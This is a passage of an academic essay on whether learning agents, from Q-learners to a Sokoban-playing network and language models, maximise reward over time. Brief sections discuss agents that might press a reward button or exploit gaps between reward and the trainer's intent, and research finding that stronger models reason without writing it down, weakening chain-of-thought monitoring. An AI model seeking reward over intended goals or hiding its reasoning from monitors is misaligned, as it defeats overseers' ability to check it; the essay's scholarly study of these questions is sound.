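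This is a good objection to the idea that deliberation about ends always comes before planning. The woman may well have thought about where her documents were before she chose Monday. But the evidence in the abstract comes from tasks with several stages, like the one with the ships, in which people make their next choice almost immediately. They never have to keep to a decision overnight while a more attractive option is available. So even if she reached her decision by simulation, we still need to explain why she doesn't repeat the simulation on Monday and decide differently.

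An intention to file the form on Monday represents a future action and a time. It doesn't include a total of costs and benefits, and it helps the woman because she doesn't recalculate that total. If she recalculated it on Monday, her present bias would lead her to put off filing.

### Choosing without a total

The model-based agent at the fork calculated a total, but it could have switched without one. Once it predicts 4 units on the right after two steps, it can see that the 5 on the left is larger and sooner. This comparison is the first check in Rubinstein's procedure, and it requires no discounting.

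A total becomes useful when one reward is larger and the other comes sooner. If the reward on the right falls to 6, going right is worth 4.86 and the agent should go left. If it falls only to 7, going right is worth 5.67 and the agent should keep going right. Even then, the agent could manage with a rule such as "go right if there are at least 6.2 units at the end". But this rule fails if the path becomes longer or the reward on the left changes, and each new combination would need a different rule. Giving each path a single number is much simpler, especially when there are many paths to compare. An agent that faces new trade-offs therefore has good reason to represent a total, though this doesn't prove that it must.

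None of these abilities requires awareness of maximising. The closest case is the woman with the form, who does better at a daily risk of 10 per cent because she predicts her own choices. To predict them, she has to represent herself as someone who will keep putting things off, not as a maximiser.

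## When should a learning system be called rational over time?

The model-free learner and the model-based agent both go right at the fork, and neither has to be aware that it is maximising. Whether to call either of them rational depends on what we mean by the word. In *Meanings of Rationality* (2006), the zoologist Alex Kacelnik distinguished three meanings. Philosophers and psychologists usually call a choice rational if it comes from good reasoning, whether or not it turns out well. Economists require only that choices be consistent enough for some utility function to describe them. Biologists ask whether behaviour promotes an animal's fitness, roughly its success in passing on its genes, in the conditions where its species evolved.

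These meanings lead to different verdicts on someone who acts from habit. Suppose a woman has saved a tenth of her pay since her first job and no longer thinks about it. If a rational choice has to come from reasoning at the time, she isn't choosing rationally, though she may be if the reasoning she did when she started saving still counts. An economist will find her consistent, but she would have been just as consistent if she had never saved anything. A biologist could call her habit irrational, without criticising it, because a comfortable old age may do little to spread her genes.

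*Peacemaking among Inconsistent Rationalities?* (Berg and Gigerenzer, 2006) discusses a chapter by Kacelnik and two colleagues, which showed that economists' consistency conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient for behaviour to be biologically adaptive. Animals sometimes try actions that bring them less energy in the short term, which is sensible if they might learn something. Q-learning requires the same kind of experiment. The learner at the fork must sometimes take the 5 even when it values the other path at 8.1, and anyone who expected consistent choices would count this as a mistake. An animal that always went left would be consistent but would never find the 10.

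Most software does not reproduce, so biological fitness does not apply to it. The nearest equivalent is success at whatever its training rewarded, and some philosophers think a history of such training can give a system goals.

### Agency, reasons and intent

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, asks what makes a system an agent. The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed that a system acts when it has learned to respond to an internal state because that state correlates with something in its surroundings. For example, a bird may learn to peck when its visual system detects red pellets. Butlin thinks this condition is too easy to satisfy. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, meets it because it learned to answer "panda" when shown pandas, but it isn't pursuing anything.

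During training, AlexNet received the correct label for each picture, and its answer had no effect on which picture came next. A reinforcement learner receives only a reward, and its actions affect which situation it faces next. It therefore has to learn to take actions that earn nothing now but lead to rewards later. Butlin calls this instrumental behaviour and considers it enough for minimal agency. The learner at the fork behaves this way when it goes right, because its first step earns nothing and it takes that step only because a reward of 10 followed on earlier trips.

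Many habits pass this test. A driver turns left at the church without thinking because that turn has always taken her home. The saver's habit of copying her father fails the test, because the results of her payments have not shaped how she saves. She is still an agent, but for reasons other than this habit.

Minimal agency falls well short of rationality. A Q-learner that never tries the right-hand path is still an agent, but a badly informed one.

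Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that systems that use a model of their environment to search forward through what might happen are also capable of a kind of agency that "may reasonably be called action for reasons". The model-based agent at the fork qualifies because it turns left when it predicts that the other path leads to only 4 units.

The driver can easily tell a passenger why she turned at the church without having searched first, so acting for a reason can't require a search every time. It more plausibly depends on what the agent is capable of. If the driver saw that the road was closed, she would think ahead and choose another route. The model-free learner can't do this, however well its habits serve it.

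Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, attribute intent even to agents that never look ahead. Once such an agent has finished learning, it looks up an action for the situation it is in, which they compare to a person acting quickly from habit. The philosopher Markus Schlosser holds that habitual actions can be intentional. If he is right, intending an action doesn't require planning it each time.

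To find out what an agent intends, Ashton and Franklin use a test from the legal philosopher Antony Duff. By this test, a person intends an effect if she would consider her action a failure without it. In an agent that stores values, they suggest looking for something like disappointment. If the learner expects a reward of 10 at the last step and gets 4, its prediction error is −6. If someone has only repainted the wall there, the error is zero. By Duff's test, the learner intended to get the reward and had no intention about the wall.

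The test works well for human habits. If the driver finds herself on the road to her office on a Saturday, her annoyance shows that she didn't intend to go there. On Monday, the same habit takes her there and she is satisfied. The habit works the same way on both days, but it carries out an intention only on Monday.

However, human habits are a weaker precedent than they seem. On Schlosser's account, the person must be able to become conscious of the intention that guides her, or must have consciously formed a relevant one in the past. The driver once decided to take her job, but the learner has never consciously decided anything. The prediction error is also −6 whether the reward has shrunk or another animal has eaten most of it, so it doesn't show what went wrong.

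Ashton and Franklin accept that such an agent can't explain its own actions. They suggest that perhaps we can call it intentional only when we consider it together with the environment that trained it. Intent would then depend partly on the agent's history, whereas the driver can usually tell us what she intends without explaining how she learned to drive.

### Which total?

We can't tell whether an agent has chosen well over time until we specify the quantity it is supposed to maximise. The agent at the fork has been maximising the discounted reward from a single trip. But animals often return to the same places, and ecologists tend to judge them by their reward rate, which is the total reward they collect divided by the total time they take.

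Suppose that after collecting either reward, the agent needs some number of steps to get back to the fork. The left path gives a reward of 5 at once, and the right path still gives a reward of 10 after two steps.

| Steps back to the fork | Reward per step, always left | Reward per step, always right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 1.67 |

The agent should go left when the way back is short, because it could make two more trips in the two extra steps that going right takes. When the way back is long, those steps matter less, so it should go right.

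Sutlief, Walters and colleagues, in *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making*, worked out how an agent that maximises its reward rate would value a delayed reward. They looked for the immediate reward that would leave its overall rate the same. If the reward is r and takes time t to get, and if the agent otherwise spends time T between such opportunities and earns ρ per step during it, the delayed reward is worth

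(r − ρt) × T / (T + t)

If the agent earns nothing in between, ρ is 0 and this becomes r / (1 + t/T), which is hyperbolic discounting. With one step back to the fork, the 10 is worth 3.33, and with four steps back it is worth 6.67. A psychologist who offered this agent a series of choices would conclude that it discounted hyperbolically. But the agent prefers earlier rewards only because it could spend the time it saves earning something else.

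The agent can also seem to reverse its preferences without doing so. When the return to the fork takes one step, it goes left. Now suppose a two-step corridor leads to the fork, so that the 5 comes after two steps and the 10 after four. Going left now earns 5 every three steps, or 1.67 per step, and going right earns 10 every five steps, or 2 per step, so the agent plans to go right. It keeps to this plan at the end of the corridor, where the 5 is immediate and a present-biased agent might change its mind, because it has to walk the corridor on every trip. Each trip includes three steps outside the right path, so at the fork the 10 is worth 6, more than the immediate 5.

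The same formula explains why an agent might be more patient about larger sums. Suppose it earns 1 unit per step elsewhere and spends four steps there between opportunities. A reward of 10 after two steps is then worth 5.33, or 53 per cent of its size, while a reward of 100 is worth 65.33, or 65 per cent. The agent gives up the same earnings elsewhere in both cases, and they are a smaller share of the larger reward. Economists have often treated this pattern as a sign of irrationality in people.

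Real animals still make mistakes by this standard. They are close to optimal when they take or leave a single opportunity, but too impatient when they choose between a small reward soon and a larger one later. Sutlief and colleagues think this is probably because animals give too little weight to the time they spend outside the opportunity they are considering. An animal with four steps back to the fork that acts as if there were only one will value the 10 at 3.33 and wrongly go left. The same error does no harm when the animal takes or leaves a single opportunity, because the right choice then depends only on whether the opportunity yields reward at a higher rate than everything else. This explanation fits the pattern of mistakes, but it comes from a mathematical analysis, and experiments would have to show that animals misjudge time in this way.

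Maximising reward rate and maximising discounted reward can lead to different actions even if the agent counts all its future trips. Suppose the way back takes three steps and the discount factor is 0.8. Going left every time is worth 10.2 in total after discounting, and going right every time is worth 9.5, so an agent that maximises discounted reward goes left. But going right earns 2 per step and going left only 1.67, so an agent that maximises reward rate goes right, and neither agent has made a mistake.

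Even agents that discount the future needn't use a single rate. In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) starts from seven conditions that a rational agent's preferences should meet, four of which come from expected utility theory. The other three require the agent to be indifferent between plans that lead to exactly the same events, to be dynamically consistent, and to care less and less about what happens beyond a horizon as that horizon moves further into the future.

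A discount factor that varies with the agent's situation and action can meet all seven conditions. It can be greater than 1 for a while, as long as the agent discounts in the long run. For example, the learner at the fork might have a factor of 0.9 for the first step to the right and 1.1 for the second, which would make the 10 worth 9.9. The learner still sticks to its plans, because each step multiplies the value of everything that could follow it by the same positive number, which leaves the ranking of those options unchanged.

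Pitis also gives an example that no single discount factor can fit. An agent walks along a cliff for ever, on a low, middle or high path, and can jump down one level at a time but never climb back. It assigns utilities of 100, 0 and 50 to staying on the low, middle and high paths, and further utilities to routes that include jumps. These preferences don't seem irrational. But if we use a fixed discount factor to calculate rewards from the high path and the routes with jumps, the low path gets a utility of −30 and the middle path −20. This ranks the middle path above the low one, and no other fixed factor puts them in the right order.

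Engineers usually fix one discount factor before training begins, mainly for convenience. The system may then maximise its total discounted reward perfectly and still weigh earlier against later rewards differently from how its users would want, if their preferences are like those of the walker on the cliff.

### Plans inside a Sokoban player

A training method doesn't settle what the trained system represents, either. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a neural network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can prevent them from solving the puzzle many moves later.

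The network learned by reinforcement over 250 million moves without being given a model of the game, so engineers call it model-free. Yet earlier researchers had found that networks of this type solved more puzzles if they had to wait before moving. This could have been a sign of planning, or the network could have learned a complicated set of rules of thumb that happened to work better after a delay.

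Bush and colleagues studied the network with linear probes, which are simple formulas that predict a particular piece of information from a network's internal activity. For each square of the grid, one probe predicted whether the player would later step onto it, and from which direction. Another predicted whether the player would later push a box off it, and which way. The probes were far more accurate when given the network's activity than when given the board alone, so the network had already computed much of what it was going to do. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

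The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at once, and sometimes the network replaced a blocked route with a longer one that worked. When the researchers made the network stand still for five steps, the probes' predictions became more accurate with each round of extra computation. During training, the network began to benefit from waiting at about the time these predictions became accurate.

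To check that the network uses these routes, Bush and colleagues built 200 puzzles where the player could reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 where it could push a box along a short or a long route. The network normally took the short one. They then altered its activity by adding the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and the pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one. As a control, they added random patterns of similar strength. The percentages show how often the network then solved the puzzle by the long route, for each of the three layers they altered.

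| | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, probe patterns | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's route, random patterns | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe patterns | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random patterns | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

This is good evidence that the plans guide the network's actions. The evidence that it compares plans by their consequences is less direct, because it comes mainly from examples in which the network seemed to detect a problem and change its plan. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second game and in another type of network, but they leave open whether an ordinary network can learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

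The Sokoban player predicts what its actions will lead to, so it isn't model-free in the sense that matters for how an agent chooses. If it does search forward, it may also meet Butlin's condition for acting for reasons. A Q-learner with a table of values doesn't meet that condition, though both learned from rewards without a built-in model. This is why experimenters use tests such as changing the reward, instead of relying on how an animal or program was trained.

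The plans don't include timing or total reward. An arrow shows which way the next box will leave a square, but not how many moves from now. Bush and colleagues didn't look for an estimate of future reward, so their experiments don't show whether the network also has one or uses it to choose between routes.

### Trained by reward or aiming at it

Ashton and Franklin hold that reinforcement learners have aims because they necessarily have a reward function. But the reward function is part of the training process, and nothing in the trained system has to represent reward. The AI researcher Alex Turner argued for this distinction in a 2022 post, *Reward is not the optimization target*. In Turner's view, a reward strengthens whatever in the network led to it. If the Sokoban player received rewards for getting boxes onto targets, it may simply have become a system that gets boxes onto targets.

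The difference would show up if someone installed a button at the fork that sent a reward of 100 straight to the learner. Different agents would treat the button differently:

- A Q-learner that has never pressed it has no reason to start. If it presses the button by chance, the value of doing so rises and it will keep pressing.
- A search program that ranks plans by predicted reward will press it on the first visit, provided that its model includes what the button does.
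- An agent that aims at the food on the right-hand path could know exactly what the button does and still walk past it.

Before the button arrived, all three could have had the same training and made the same choices.

Some critics of Turner's argument reply that training may still produce agents that aim at reward. Such an agent would do well wherever it could work out what earned reward, even where getting boxes onto targets did not. The reply is strongest when the reward often differs from what the trainer wanted and the agent knows enough about its training to exploit the difference. In a puzzle where the reward always comes from getting boxes onto targets, an agent that wants the reward and one that wants the boxes on the targets earn the same reward, so training cannot favour either.

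If the agent aims at the food, ignoring the button is not a mistake by its own standard, only by the standard of someone who assumed that its goal was to maximise reward.

### A thousand dollars now or later

Language models first learn to predict text, much of it written by people. Developers then train them further, partly through reinforcement learning. Researchers can ask them the questions about money and delay that psychologists ask people.

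In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) had models choose between $1,000 now and a different sum, up to 30 times larger, one to sixty months later. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that a model valued as much as $1,000 now. A hyperbolic curve closely fitted the answers of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, while a constant discount factor fitted them poorly. Hyperbolic curves also fitted larger models better than smaller ones.

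The shape of the curve doesn't establish that larger models give considerable weight to the future, which is how Mazeika and colleagues interpreted it. A hyperbolic discounter who halves the value of a reward after one month values a reward five years away at 1/61 of its full value, or 1.6 per cent, whereas a constant discounter with a factor of 0.99 a month values it at 55 per cent. The researchers also excluded models with inconsistent answers from the main analysis, so the orderly curves don't describe language models in general.

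*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports much less orderly results. If a model is trading money against time, it should be more likely to wait when waiting pays more, and less likely when the delay is longer. Most of the models tested, including several that reason at length before answering, did not show this pattern consistently.

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, found that language models discounted future rewards between three and eight times less steeply than people. At the typical human rate in their comparison, $50 in 100 days is worth about $22 today, while at the models' rates it is worth more than $33. But the models' rates were unstable. When they wrote out their reasoning first, one small model discounted more steeply and a larger one less steeply.

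Rios-Sialer and colleagues also gave models a test with a right answer. A model could choose $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years. The deadline was one to five years away, so only the first option could pay out in time. Qwen3-4B, the small model they studied most closely, chose the ten-year option about half the time. Its choice depended on the order of the two options, and the size of the later sum made almost no difference. Of the 30 models tested, only leading commercial ones got 95 to 100 per cent right, and some of the smaller models in that group relied on a crude rule that failed when the deadline was further away.

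Yet the small model's internal activity contained much information about time. Deadlines from seconds to centuries formed ordered clusters, and a probe could tell short-term from long-term preferences with 99 per cent accuracy. By altering this activity, the researchers could also more than triple the odds that the model favoured long-term answers. They call this evidence suggestive. If this activity does represent time, the model is the reverse of the agent in Brown's argument, because it represents time and still chooses badly over time.

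Even when a model's answers are consistent, they may not express a preference of its own. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) includes an exchange in which a model had to choose between 20 cents in four weeks and an earlier payment that fell from 20 cents to 13. When asked how it had decided, the model wrote that it had no use for money and had estimated how impatient a typical person would be, citing research on hyperbolic discounting. This account may be wrong, as people's explanations of their own choices often are. But it could plausibly explain why models' answers sometimes resemble human ones, because models learn from text that includes the experiments and their results.

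The questions may also not predict well what a model will do as an agent, on tasks where early steps affect later ones. Observing the agent at work is necessary to find out whether it sacrifices later results for quick ones.

A model's written reasoning is limited evidence of how it chooses. A model might write out a discounted sum and choose on some other basis, or it might calculate the sum without writing anything. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models which predict text more accurately after their initial training are better at reasoning without writing it down. So as models improve, the lack of a written total becomes weaker evidence that a model hasn't calculated one.

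### Five choosers and four meanings

The table below compares five kinds of chooser on the four meanings of "maximises" that the pension saver illustrated. The total is discounted utility for the person, and discounted reward for the Q-learner, the search program and the Sokoban network. For the language-model agent, it is whatever the user has asked it to maximise.

| | Chooses as a maximiser would | Estimates the total internally | Explicitly represents the total and uses it | Is aware that it is maximising |
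|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learner | Yes, once its values are correct | Yes | Only to choose and learn among actions it has values for | No |
| Search program that adds up predicted rewards | Yes, if its model is accurate and it searches far enough | Yes | Yes, for each plan it compares | No, searching doesn't require it |
| Sokoban network | On many puzzles, but it fails to solve some | Unknown | Unknown, since the probes looked for routes | No evidence that it is |
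| Language-model agent | Depends on the model and the task | Unknown | Sometimes in writing, but often unknown whether the written total guides the choice | Unknown |
| Person | Sometimes | Disputed | Sometimes, but rarely for a whole life | Seldom |
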